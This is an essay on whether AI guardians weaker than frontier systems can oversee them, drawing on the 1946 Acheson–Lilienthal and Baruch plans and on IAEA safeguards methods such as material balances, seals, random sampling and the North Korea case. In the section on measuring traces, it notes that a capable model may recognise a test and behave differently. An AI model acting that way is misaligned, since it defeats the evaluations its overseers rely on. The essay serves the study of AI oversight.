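# Nuclear inspection as a precedent for AI guardians less capable than the systems they watch

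## What would an AI guardian do, and what is nuclear inspection?

In nuclear inspection, outsiders check what a state does with its uranium and plutonium and, under some treaties, with its weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, does most of this work. Its inspectors visit power stations, fuel plants and laboratories, compare the operators' records with what is there, and tell governments when the two do not match. Few of these inspectors could design a nuclear weapon, while some of the states they have inspected employed people who could, or who had made substantial progress toward doing so.

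People working on AI controls have begun to study this record. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) imagines an agreement under which the countries that lead in AI would allow certain high-risk projects only after an independent safety auditor approved them. He calls the example optimistic. The auditor would have to judge systems that may outdo any human expert at some of the tasks that matter, so one idea is to give all or part of the job to another AI system.

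"Guardian" here means an AI system, or a body that uses one, whose task is to detect or stop dangerous AI that others build or run. It might be a program that checks a data centre's records for undeclared work, a model that questions another model to find out what the other can do, or an inspectorate of human officials who rely on such tools.

### Why the guardian's own ability matters

The capability frontier, the level of the most capable AI systems at a given time, moves quickly. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, put the cycle at 6 to 24 months. They contrast this with chemical weapons, which have changed so little that inspection procedures from 1997 still largely work. A guardian that matched the best AI systems last year may be well behind them now.

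If a guardian has to be a frontier system to do its job, it has the same risks as the systems it watches. Thieves could steal it, its owners could misuse it, and it could behave in ways its makers did not intend. It would probably also have privileged access to other people's work. Its builders would have to enter the race for the most capable AI and stay in it, since every advance by a developer would require another advance in the guardian. A rival government would find it hard to tell such a project from an attempt to take the lead.

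A guardian below the frontier would avoid much of this. Its operators could pick an older model that researchers had studied for longer, and more states could afford to run one. However, the companies or models it watches might know how to fool it. How serious that risk is depends on what kind of ability detection needs, and nuclear inspection is one of the few fields with decades of experience in detecting things that cleverer people wanted to hide.

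### What a bomb programme involves

A state that wants a nuclear weapon must first obtain nuclear material, which in practice means mining or importing uranium. Natural uranium cannot be used in a bomb, so the state must then produce fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which every nuclear weapon requires. Enrichment raises the share of one uranium isotope (a variety of an element with its own atomic weight) far above its natural level. Plutonium forms as a by-product in a reactor, and reprocessing then separates it from the used fuel. The last step is weaponisation, which turns the fissile material into a working explosive device.

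Baker describes acquiring weapon-usable material as the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon, and weaponisation, the design and assembly of the bomb, as relatively simple. Acquiring the material is also slow, since reactors and enrichment plants take years to build, and it is the step outsiders have the best chance of detecting. Uranium and plutonium are fairly rare and give off radiation, and the plants that process them are industrial sites with staff, suppliers and buildings visible in satellite pictures. Weaponisation, however, can take place in workshops that look like any others.

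Nuclear power needs much of the same equipment as nuclear weapons. Centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for power stations, can make weapon-usable uranium if the operator rearranges them. So an inspector can learn little about an enrichment plant's purpose just by seeing it. The inspector has to know what uranium went in, what came out and where it is now, and knowing how a warhead works is of limited help with that.

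### The IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The IAEA was founded in 1957, four years after President Eisenhower proposed such an organisation to the United Nations. An American plan of 1946 would have created a far more ambitious body, whose inspectors would themselves lead the nuclear field. The IAEA was given the narrower task of checking what states declared to it. Its main legal basis today is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970.

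Under the treaty, the closest scrutiny falls on states that officially have no nuclear weapons. The treaty recognises the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. The other members, 186 by the count in the IAEA's *Legally bound*, have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounts, measurements and inspections for checking that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The five nuclear-weapon states have only voluntary agreements with the agency, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards legal framework*. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, though according to the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, all three have put some civil facilities under inspection.

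The operation is modest in size. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field checks across 191 states, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Baker puts its 2022 verification budget at about $150 million.

The IAEA detects violations but does not stop them. When it finds a serious problem, it reports to the United Nations, and governments decide what happens next, so the nuclear record has little to offer on AI guardians that would halt a dangerous project by themselves. Baker explains that the agency can, in theory, report a state because it cannot confirm compliance, without having to show that the state is diverting material to weapons. In practice, it seems to save its reports for cases with fairly clear evidence.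 Still, a rule of this kind helps an inspector who knows less than the state it inspects, because a state that cannot or will not explain itself can be reported even if nobody has worked out what it is doing.

Nor does anyone in the field expect certainty. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) say in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* that verification aims at "sufficient confidence". They treat how much is sufficient as a political question that depends on the stakes and on how the parties have behaved before.

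### Special inspections, and treaties between nuclear powers

Most IAEA inspections are routine. Inspectors go to declared facilities, where the basic agreement limits them to particular points through which nuclear material should flow. The IAEA may carry out a special inspection, which goes further, when the information from a state, including the state's own explanations, is not enough for the agency to do its job. Refusing a special inspection can become a reason to go to the Security Council, and Baker notes that this has happened.

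In 1991, the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme showed how much the routine system could miss. The agency's members then negotiated the Additional Protocol, an optional further agreement that gives inspectors access to more places, in most cases at 24 hours' notice. More than half of the treaty's non-nuclear-weapon states have adopted it.

People also use "special inspection" more loosely, for investigations of an entire weapons programme in a country that has lost a war or has chosen to open up. South Africa chose to open up. It dismantled its nuclear weapons and then gave the IAEA what Mayhew and colleagues describe as "any time, anywhere" access, which the agency used to reconstruct the programme's history and check that it had found every part of it. These investigations require more knowledge of weapons than counting fuel rods does.

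Treaties between nuclear powers work differently. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, agreed to limit or scrap missiles, bombers and warheads, and mostly sent their own officials to check on each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked at 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and found that two-party treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched the traffic at its gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

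The IAEA also checks for something different: whether a state has left anything out of its declaration, whereas the American and Soviet inspectors mainly checked whether the declared numbers were right. Both countries had built such missiles, so neither side lacked expertise. It is not obvious how much of that expertise the inspectors needed at Votkinsk, since according to Baker the monitors at such sites relied on visual checks, length and weight measurements and, when necessary, an X-ray scanner. The last of the American-Russian treaties has expired, and nothing had replaced it when Mayhew and colleagues wrote in April 2026. Nuclear test bans form a separate group and are monitored from a distance with sensors.

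### Some terms from AI

Compute is the amount of computation used to train or run an AI system. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point. In the training run that produces a model, thousands of specialised chips process a very large body of data, sometimes for months, and adjust the model's internal numbers, called model weights, until it performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Unlike plutonium, weights can be stolen by copying them, which leaves the original in place.

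An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do. For instance, testers may give it programming problems or check whether it will help with something harmful. In one of Baker's examples of a rule that states might agree on, a large training run would have to stop if the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks passed a certain level on an objective test. To enforce this rule, an inspector would need to know that the run was taking place and have a test that reliably measured that ability.

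The second of these has no close equivalent in routine safeguards. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. In their view, this changes the inspector's question from whether a substance is present to whether a capability is dangerous.

### Four kinds of technical parity

An AI guardian does not need every technical ability of the system it watches, just as an auditor can check a brewery's accounts without being able to brew good beer or run the firm well. She does need to recognize a false invoice, count the barrels in the cellar, and read the water meter to estimate how much beer the firm could have made. These skills will not help her if the firm has a second cellar that she never hears about.

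Technical parity can mean matching the inspected party's skill at building the thing, recognising it, measuring its traces, or knowing where to look.

Parity in building is what most people have in mind. For a nuclear inspector it would mean being able to make a bomb, and for a guardian, being able to train or match a model as capable as the ones it watches. This is the only one of the four that by definition requires a guardian to be at the frontier. The other three might also require it if they can't be done without the ability to build, so it matters a lot whether they can.

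Some signs of a violation take more expertise to recognize than others. Between 2002 and 2006 Syria's atomic energy authority bought large quantities of barite, a heavy mineral. Syria told the IAEA that the barite was for shielding radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents gave its purpose as acid filtration. Baker cites the episode, which comes from an IAEA report that concluded that Syria had very likely tried to build a secret reactor. Anyone can see that the two stated purposes conflict. Seeing why a country with a hidden reactor might want barite takes more knowledge, but far less than building one. With AI, the gap between the knowledge needed to recognize a violation and the knowledge needed to commit one may be narrower. To notice a cleverly hidden flaw in software, for example, a guardian may need to be nearly as good a programmer as whoever put it there.

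A nuclear inspector can wipe a surface with a cloth and send the cloth to a laboratory, which tests it for traces of nuclear material. Most of the skill is in the laboratory and its instruments. The traces of AI development might include electricity use, records of chip sales, or a model's scores in an evaluation. The scores are harder to rely on because a capable model may recognise that somebody is testing it and act differently, whereas a drum of uranium weighs the same whether or not an inspector is present.

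Knowing where to look depends partly on expertise, because someone who understands how a weapons programme fits together can guess what must exist besides the buildings inspectors are shown. It also depends on legal access, satellites and informants, and the IAEA gets some of its leads from what national intelligence agencies choose to share. Before 1991 the agency was reasonably well equipped to measure material at the sites Iraq had declared, but the weapons work was happening at undeclared sites. An AI guardian could miss a data centre in the same way, or it could inspect the right data centre but examine the wrong one of several hundred training runs.

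## Why did the 1946 plan want inspectors to lead the field?

The first people to study nuclear inspection closely decided that inspectors would have to be better at nuclear technology than anyone they inspected. In January 1946 an American government committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power authority in Tennessee, led the group. Its best-known member was Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. The other three were senior men at Bell Telephone, Monsanto and General Electric. The group had full access to the American bomb project and wrote what is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report in about seven weeks.

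Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) explain in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that they first looked for an inspection system that would work, but unanimously concluded that inspection alone would not be enough. They rejected a system roughly like today's treaty promises and safeguards.

The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease the world's uranium, run the plants that make fissile material, and have a monopoly on research into atomic explosives. Nations and companies would keep the safer work under licence, such as running small research reactors and using radioactive materials in medicine. Inspection would largely be a by-product of the Authority's other work. The consultants had several reasons for this, some of which call for more expertise than others.

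### Knowledge that goes stale

One reason, the consultants argued, was that nobody can search intelligently for a factory without having heard of the principle on which it works. An operator who discovers a way to evade the inspectors will keep it secret, so in a field changing this fast, the controlling agency would have to be at least as inventive as anyone trying to get past it.

The report later also called for the agency to be in the "very forefront of technical competence", because a body with only police powers would soon "not know enough" to recognise new dangers or to notice when a line of research was heading toward weapons.

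Their example was Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the United States separated uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need, from ordinary uranium. The plants there were enormous and used huge amounts of electricity. The consultants thought this would probably always be true of such plants, but pointed out that no law of nature required it. An inspector who expected a second Oak Ridge might overlook a smaller plant that worked differently, as centrifuge plants later did. The consultants also wanted the Authority to learn about electricity demand through its contacts in the power business, since high demand could reveal a separation plant. A process that used less electricity would have made that clue unreliable.

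*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, says in its chapter on the Authority's duties that the Authority must do its own research on atomic explosives. If a material other than uranium or thorium (a related metal that can be turned into bomb material with uranium's help) proved dangerous, the Authority should be the first to know, so that governments could extend the controls in time. When inspection was necessary, engineers or scientists "far more knowledgeable than those inspected" would do it and would also give the operators useful advice.

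The consultants thought that people who did not design reactors or survey ores would lack the feel for new developments that a good inspector needs. That was plausible in 1946, when a few secret projects held most of the practical knowledge. Their reasoning is a strong argument that inspectors have to keep learning, but a weaker one that they have to build anything. The consultants also expected ordinary contact between the Authority's scientists and those in national and private laboratories to greatly reduce the chance of a dangerous development going unnoticed. A body some way behind the leaders could have such contact.

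The consultants also argued that the basic physics was secure, even if other parts of the field were changing. Some people had claimed that it would soon be possible to extract atomic energy from clay, which would have made control nearly hopeless. The consultants said nobody could make atomic explosives without uranium and saw no evidence that this would soon change. They designed their controls to hold for the next decade or two. An inspectorate that can rely on a fact like the uranium requirement has less need to keep up with everything else.

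The consultants were at the frontier, but they still misjudged which facts were secure. They allowed nations to run some reactors partly because they believed in "denaturing", which meant adding something to fissile material that made it useless for bombs but still good for power, though they warned that new methods might change this. Baruch, whose own plan followed in June, said that the public had overestimated denaturing as a safety measure. Nobody had yet demonstrated denaturing in practice when Wu (1972) reviewed the episode for the US Congress in *The Baruch Plan*. The consultants had also counted on uranium's geology to limit the area that needed watching, but Wu adds that uranium later turned up in places where nobody had expected it in 1946.

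### Who would take the job

The consultants also doubted that an inspectorate could hire good people. They cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, like the one at Oak Ridge, would need 300 inspectors if a nation ran it. The inspectors would check accounts and instruments, question staff of every rank, and keep track of where scientists worked, probably including students. The consultants thought that few able scientists would want to spend their careers looking for evidence of bad faith. The job might attract the sort of man who had joined the "prohibition squads" that enforced the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s.

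To attract good staff, the consultants wanted the agency to develop nuclear power and medical isotopes as well as carry out inspections. They reasoned that airlines attracted talented young people because air travel was growing, and that such an agency might do the same. On this view the agency needs interesting work mainly so that it can recruit, and that work need not be the most advanced in the world. The evidence was thin, consisting of two analogies and the consultants' own sense of what scientists like. Recruitment is still a concern for bodies that evaluate AI models, which now compete with the developers for staff.

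### Rivalry between nations

The consultants called national rivalry the heart of the difficulty. Because peaceful and military nuclear work overlap, a country that builds up a peaceful industry also moves closer to a bomb. Its neighbours know this and have only its promise not to build one. Their suspicion gives them a motive to start secret work, and the more countries do so, the more reasonable the suspicion becomes. Inspectors would make things worse by questioning a country's honesty in front of its citizens, and accusations of bribery and obstruction would follow.

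The consultants wrote that no amount of ingenuity or technical competence could cope with this pressure. If so, better inspectors would not have saved the system the consultants rejected. They proposed taking the dangerous plants away from nations, a remedy that has more to do with who owns the plants than with what inspectors know.

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff had made a similar point in *Guidance as to the Military Implications of a United Nations Commission*, a secret paper of January 1946. They wrote that inspection could be relatively effective only if the teams fully understood how to make atomic weapons. But they doubted that any great power would trust reports from foreign inspectors, however well trained. They compared the problem to narcotics control, where national inspectors worked under international supervision with some success, but dealers still sold drugs all over the world.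 Since even a small leak of bomb material could be disastrous, they put more weight on the threat of war against a violator.

### A mine as a warning light

If any country may mine uranium for peaceful use, an inspector has to work out what each mine's output is for. Under the consultants' plan only the Authority could mine it, so anyone else who opened a mine would be breaking the rules, whatever their stated purpose. The consultants called this a "red light". The same rule covered reactors that made plutonium and plants that separated isotopes. The consultants thought it far easier to discover an operation that should not exist than to catch a lawful operation doing something unlawful.

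This argument implies that inspectors need less expertise, while the argument about stale knowledge implies that they need more. Inspectors must know reactors well to judge whether operators are secretly making bomb material, but they can know much less if they only have to establish that a reactor exists and that the Authority did not build it. The consultants expected the Authority to need large-scale, systematic inspection only for raw materials, where much of the work would be geology.

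The consultants reconciled the two arguments by giving experts the task of deciding what to forbid. The boundary between safe and dangerous work would keep moving as the science advanced, and they thought no agency deserved confidence unless it could keep redrawing that boundary. But recognising that a new process should be forbidden takes much more knowledge than finding somebody using one already forbidden. The consultants gave both tasks to one organisation, though a small group of leading scientists could have kept the list of forbidden processes up to date for a much larger and less expert force of inspectors.

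Inspectors also have to be able to see the warning signs. The consultants admitted that a government could camouflage a mine or a plant, or put it somewhere remote, but they thought the whole effort, from the mine to the bomb, was too large to hide. Their own remark about Oak Ridge weakens this argument, because a smaller separation plant would remove one of the largest and most conspicuous parts of the effort. Where the Authority had suspicions but no right of entry, they suggested that it might take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could then ask the government to let inspectors in.

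A mine could also be lawful if it produced uranium as a by-product. Wu describes how John Hancock, one of Baruch's advisers, objected that a country's economy might depend on such a mine, and that no such country would accept international ownership. Finding the mine would then not be evidence of a violation, and an inspector would again have to track the material that came out of it.

### What happened to the plan

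President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an adviser to earlier presidents, to present the American proposal to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. His speech, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) prints, kept the requirement that the Authority work at the forefront of the field and put it more strongly. The Authority was to lead the world in atomic knowledge in order to "comprehend, and therefore to detect, misuse of atomic energy". It would also have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. Baruch kept the warning light too, but replaced ownership of mines with a vaguer "dominion" over uranium and thorium after mining interests objected.

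A guardian that leads the field also holds the most dangerous things in it, and both plans had to deal with this. Barnard and colleagues accepted that the Authority could not defend its plants against the country they stood in. They wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among nations, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would still have their own. Baruch estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, while one that seized an Authority plant might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. The Authority's lead was supposed to help it detect misuse, but it would also have given a government willing to break the rules a much faster route to a weapon.

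That autumn the commission's Scientific and Technical Committee found nothing in the known science to suggest that effective control was impossible. It took no position on the politics or on which system to adopt. The finding was encouraging for any kind of control, but it did not settle whether the controllers had to lead the science. The committee's report was included in the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946). Judging by the table of contents, the committee's report has about five pages on the production of nuclear fuels, about one on secret activities and less than one on future developments, although the case for a frontier agency depended mainly on the last two.

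The plan's failure had little to do with whether inspectors could understand a reactor. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, made a counter-proposal five days after Baruch spoke. Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, described it in a telegram as a ban on making or using atomic weapons and the destruction of existing stocks. Only the United States had any. The American plan put control first, and let the United States go on making bombs until an adequate system of control was in operation. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman would not give up American weapons without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not develop its own.

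Punishment was another obstacle. OSTI's *International Control*, a history page from the US Department of Energy, calls enforcement Baruch's one major change to the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, which had left the subject out to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch wanted certain punishment for violators and no Security Council veto to protect them, so the Soviet Union would have been unable to block action against itself. Gromyko also objected that international ownership would interfere in a state's internal affairs, and that the proposed inspections were incompatible with sovereignty. The Soviet papers collected in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

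By May 1948 the commission had reported a stalemate, and the talks stopped in November 1949. The Soviet Union had by then tested a bomb. American forecasts of when it would do so give some idea of how much leading a field helps in judging someone else's secret work. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had run much of the wartime research effort, estimated three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who had commanded the bomb project, guessed 20. It took the Soviet Union four years, with help from spies, though Wu finds it hard to say how much they helped. All three men had been at the frontier, so they knew what the Soviet Union would have to do to build a bomb, but they didn't know how far it had got.

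### What governments built

The IAEA, founded in 1957, is much closer to the kind of body that the consultants had rejected. It does no research on explosives and owns none of the reactors or enrichment plants that it inspects. The safeguards that states accepted under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, from the early 1970s on, leave the dangerous plants with governments and companies. The 1946 plan wanted inspectors who were also researchers, but Wu described the IAEA's staff in 1972 as professional inspectors who specialized in tracking nuclear material and worked more on the processing and reprocessing of fuel than on the mines, which the consultants had wanted to control first.

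Today's safeguards preserve part of the warning that the 1946 plan would have given. A state under full treaty safeguards must declare all its nuclear material, so if inspectors find enriched uranium that it never reported, they have found a violation without having to prove what the uranium was for. A declared enrichment plant gives no such warning, so inspectors there still have to judge what the uranium is for, which is the problem the consultants wanted to eliminate.

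The consultants had predicted that an inspectorate of this kind would fall behind within a very short time and then fail to recognise what it saw. The later record can test this if we distinguish inspectors' ignorance from their lack of access. The prediction would be right if inspectors saw a new process, or traces of one, and did not understand it. If they never entered the building, knowing more physics would have helped only if it had led them to suspect that the building existed.

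## How do inspectors detect diverted material without knowing how to build a bomb?

Most of the IAEA's inspectors find out how much nuclear material a state says it has, check whether it is all there, and look for traces of any the state left out. Some of this takes great skill, particularly in the laboratory, but very little of it involves knowing how a bomb works.

### How much, and how soon

Knowledge of weapons does come in at the start, because somebody has to decide how much missing material matters and how soon inspectors need to notice it. The IAEA (2022) gives both sets of figures in its *Safeguards Glossary*. The amount that matters is called a significant quantity, the approximate amount from which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235),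 and 75 kg of uranium-235 for uranium below that level, which a state would have to enrich further. The definition, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* reprints, allows for the material that a state would lose in processing, so a significant quantity is not the same as a critical mass, the smallest amount that can keep a chain reaction going.

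The time limits depend on how much work it would take to turn the material into a bomb. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of a significant quantity within one month if it is separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, within three months if the plutonium is still inside used reactor fuel, and within a year if it is natural or low-enriched uranium. In July 2025, after military attacks on Iranian nuclear sites, the IAEA reminded Iran by letter of the one-month goal for highly enriched uranium (IAEA, 2025).

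The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, has called the amounts for plutonium and highly enriched uranium technically indefensible and proposed cutting them about eightfold, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. That would bring plutonium down to about 1 kg. Other estimates fall in between. Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, put the amount at five to six kilograms per bomb, with about 25 kg enough for four or five bombs. If the critics are right, inspectors could meet all their goals and still miss several bombs' worth of material, and more careful measuring would not reveal the mistake. Correcting it would take a few people who understand weapons and a new table of figures. The inspectors would go on measuring as before, but would have to be more accurate.

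### The declaration and the balance

Along with its declaration of nuclear material, a state gives the agency the design of each plant, so that inspectors can work out where material enters, where it leaves and where it collects in between. From then on the operator keeps accounts, and inspectors check them against their own measurements. At intervals, usually about a year apart, the operator measures everything in the plant and closes the books with this sum:

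material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg. It should have 520 kg left. If the operator finds 515 kg, 5 kg is unaccounted for.

A gap between the amount of nuclear material in a plant's records and the amount measured does not mean that anyone has taken some. In *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment explains that the missing material may have left the plant, or may still be there somewhere nobody measured, such as inside a pipe. It is also possible that all the material was present and measured, and that the gap comes from the limits of the instruments. Even when nothing has been taken, the gap is almost never exactly zero, so inspectors have to decide how large a gap deserves an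 alarm.

In a large plant, measurement error alone can create a large gap between the plutonium recorded and the plutonium measured. Suppose a reprocessing plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, about what Japan's Rokkasho plant was designed for, and the measurement error on the year's balance is 1% of that amount. The standard deviation, which measures how far the result typically strays by chance, is then 80 kg. Even if nobody steals anything, the result will be more than 80 kg away from zero in about one year out of three.

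If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 80 kg, an alarm set at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg, will go off in 5% of years when nothing is taken. Someone who takes exactly 132 kg has an even chance of escaping detection, since the errors are equally likely to push the result above or below the alarm level. For a 95% chance of an alarm, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger, or about 260 kg in total, which is some 33 significant quantities. Taking only 8 kg raises the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%.

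Better instruments help, but it is hard to make them accurate enough. For an 8 kg loss to stand out equally clearly, the error on the balance would have to be about 0.03% of the plant's yearly plutonium. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the accounting methods then in use could not give high confidence of detecting the diversion of a bomb's worth of plutonium a year at plants that process much more than 100 tonnes of used fuel. Used fuel is roughly 1% plutonium, so a 100-tonne plant handles about a tonne of it, and the error would still have to be about 0.25%. The office noted that no plant above that size was yet under full safeguards, though Japan was building one at Rokkasho. It also noted that the agency had neither shown that it could safeguard such a plant nor considered that it might be unable to.

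### What monthly balances add

Inspectors can do better by closing the balance more often. About 667 kg of plutonium passes through the same plant each month, so a 1% error is 6.7 kg and inspectors have a 95% chance of noticing a loss of about 22 kg within that month. But with twelve tests a year, each with a 5% false alarm rate, an honest operator has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. If inspectors raise the alarm threshold to bring that yearly chance down to 5%, the smallest loss they can reliably detect in a month rises to about 28 kg. This is still more than three significant quantities, but it is about a tenth of the figure for an annual balance, and inspectors find out much sooner.

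A thief who takes material slowly is harder to catch. Spread over a year, 8 kg is less than 0.7 kg a month, far below what a single monthly balance can reveal. Inspectors can add up the monthly results, and if each month's errors are independent, they partly cancel. The standard deviation for the year then falls to about 23 kg and the detectable loss to about 76 kg. But if a badly calibrated instrument reads 1% low all year, the errors don't cancel, and the detectable loss is back at 260 kg. This is one reason why inspectors use their own instruments and send some samples to their own laboratories.

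Monthly balances are also harder to do, because the plant is running and much of the plutonium is dissolved in acid in tanks and pipes. "Near-real-time accountancy" estimates these amounts while the plant runs, but in 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment said the IAEA had not proven it in plants of this size. The office doubted that even this method would be accurate enough to detect the loss of one bomb's worth in a year.

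### Seals and cameras

An operator who wants to steal plutonium has to get it out of the building as well as hide the loss in the accounts. Inspectors put cameras and radiation detectors on the routes the material could take, and they seal containers after measuring the contents. While a seal is intact, the contents don't need to be measured again, so they add no new error to the balance. In the worked example, the error therefore comes only from material that is still moving, not from finished plutonium sealed in the store.

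An inspector can use a seal to confirm that material is still in its container without knowing what the material is, provided that somebody measured it properly before the container was sealed. One type of seal that the agency used for decades is a small metal cap in two halves, closed over the ends of a wire. Technicians scratch the inside of the cap at random and photograph the marks before the seal goes out, then compare the marks with the photograph when it comes back. Someone who opened the seal would have to copy the scratches exactly onto a new cap, and knowing how to design warheads would not help them do that.

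The largest plants depend heavily on these methods, but the safety they add is harder to measure than the safety added by the material balance. Inspectors can calculate the chance that the balance will reveal a given loss, but nobody has a comparable formula for the chance that a camera will record a theft, because that depends on the thief's plan. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that safeguards are more effective than measurement accuracy alone suggests, but admitted that the contribution of the other methods was very difficult to quantify.

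### Random checks

The operator keeps the records and can make the material balance come out at zero by listing plutonium that is no longer there, so inspectors have to measure some of the material themselves. They rarely have time to measure everything, so they measure a random sample.

If a store has 100 cans that should each hold 2 kg of plutonium, the operator can get 8 kg by emptying four cans and putting something of the same weight inside. If the inspectors test 52 cans, they have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the four. The operator could instead take a tenth of the plutonium from each of 40 cans. The inspectors then need to test only six cans for the same 95% chance of picking one of those 40, but they need an instrument that can tell 1.8 kg from 2 kg. They can guard against both kinds of theft by checking many cans quickly with a detector that shows only whether plutonium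 is present, and a few cans with a slower, more accurate method.

Random choice removes much of the advantage the operator gets from knowing the plant better than the inspectors do. The operator may know every valve and every weakness in the equipment, but cannot know which cans the inspectors will pick if they choose only when they arrive. The inspectors need a complete list of the cans, however, because an unlisted can has no chance of being chosen.

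### Wiping surfaces

Inspectors look for traces of undeclared material. Processing uranium or plutonium leaves tiny particles, many of them thousandths of a millimetre across, on floors, door handles and ventilation ducts. Inspectors wipe these surfaces with cloths and send the cloths to a laboratory, which finds the particles and measures their isotopes with a mass spectrometer, an instrument that sorts atoms by weight. If a plant has declared that it enriches uranium to 5% and the laboratory finds particles enriched to 60%, the operator has to explain the difference.

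Because the method can detect a single particle, it can also detect one that came from an inspector's sleeve or was already on the cloth. In Iraq, contaminated samples gave inspectors false positives. Contamination could lead to a false accusation against a government, and clean procedures do more to prevent it than weapons expertise does. The agency prepares its sampling kits in clean rooms, takes several cloth samples from the same place, and can send them to different laboratories without revealing where they came from. Inspectors also look for supporting evidence before they rely on a surprising result.

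### North Korea in 1992

These methods had their clearest success in North Korea. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. On 4 May it gave the agency a first report on its nuclear material, and a week later the agency's director general, Hans Blix, arrived with a delegation. The North Koreans showed him a building at Yongbyon, north of the capital, that they called the Radiochemical Laboratory. Blix said he would have no doubt in calling it a reprocessing plant if it were finished. According to Albright, officials there said they had separated plutonium only once, in the spring of 1990, and had obtained about 100 grams from a few damaged fuel rods. They also mentioned a few grams their scientists had separated in 1975.

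A hundred grams of plutonium is far too little for a bomb, but the inspectors had not been there in 1990 to watch. They asked for samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle freshly purified plutonium. The plant's staff were willing to help but had no proper way to reach the most radioactive waste, so they improvised. North Korean officials later said that some workers received excessive doses of radiation. The samples went to the agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria and to associated laboratories in Europe and the United States.

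Inspectors can tell from a sample of plutonium when it was separated. Reactor-made plutonium includes a little plutonium-241, half of which decays into another element, americium-241, in about 14 years. Reprocessing removes almost all the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate. After *t* years there are about e^(0.0485*t*) − 1 atoms of americium for every remaining atom of plutonium-241, or about 5 per hundred after one year, 10 after two and 16 after three. If the North Koreans had separated plutonium only in 1990, the residues should all have had about the same age. Instead the measurements pointed to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

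The isotopes did not fit the declaration either. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of plutonium-240 in the plutonium it contains. Plutonium and waste from the same fuel rods should therefore have the same share, but the laboratories found a different share in the waste and the glove boxes than in the plutonium that North Korea had presented. This suggested that some of the waste came from other fuel. The agency also calculated that the fuel had been in the reactor for longer, or at higher power, than North Korea claimed, and would therefore have contained more plutonium.

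North Korea said that some of the discrepancies arose because waste from the 1975 experiment had mixed with newer waste, and because the agency had not allowed properly for differences between fuel rods. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought this could explain a few of the discrepancies, but not those in the glove boxes. The inspectors could think of two explanations that fitted the evidence. The extra plutonium could have come from a small research reactor, in which case it amounted to a few tens of grams at most, or from the larger reactor at Yongbyon, in which case it might amount to several kilograms.

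The waste could have helped to settle the matter. On 14 September 1992 inspectors visited a military-controlled building near the laboratory and saw only one storey. They had no equipment for finding a basement. That autumn, other governments gave the agency satellite pictures showing that the building had once had two storeys and that earth had been piled around the lower one. The pictures also showed trenches running from the laboratory to the building, as if for pipes. At another site, earth and landscaping covered what had looked like a waste store of the kind found beside Soviet-supplied research reactors. Recognising such a layout takes some expertise, but the analysts only needed to know what other waste stores looked like.

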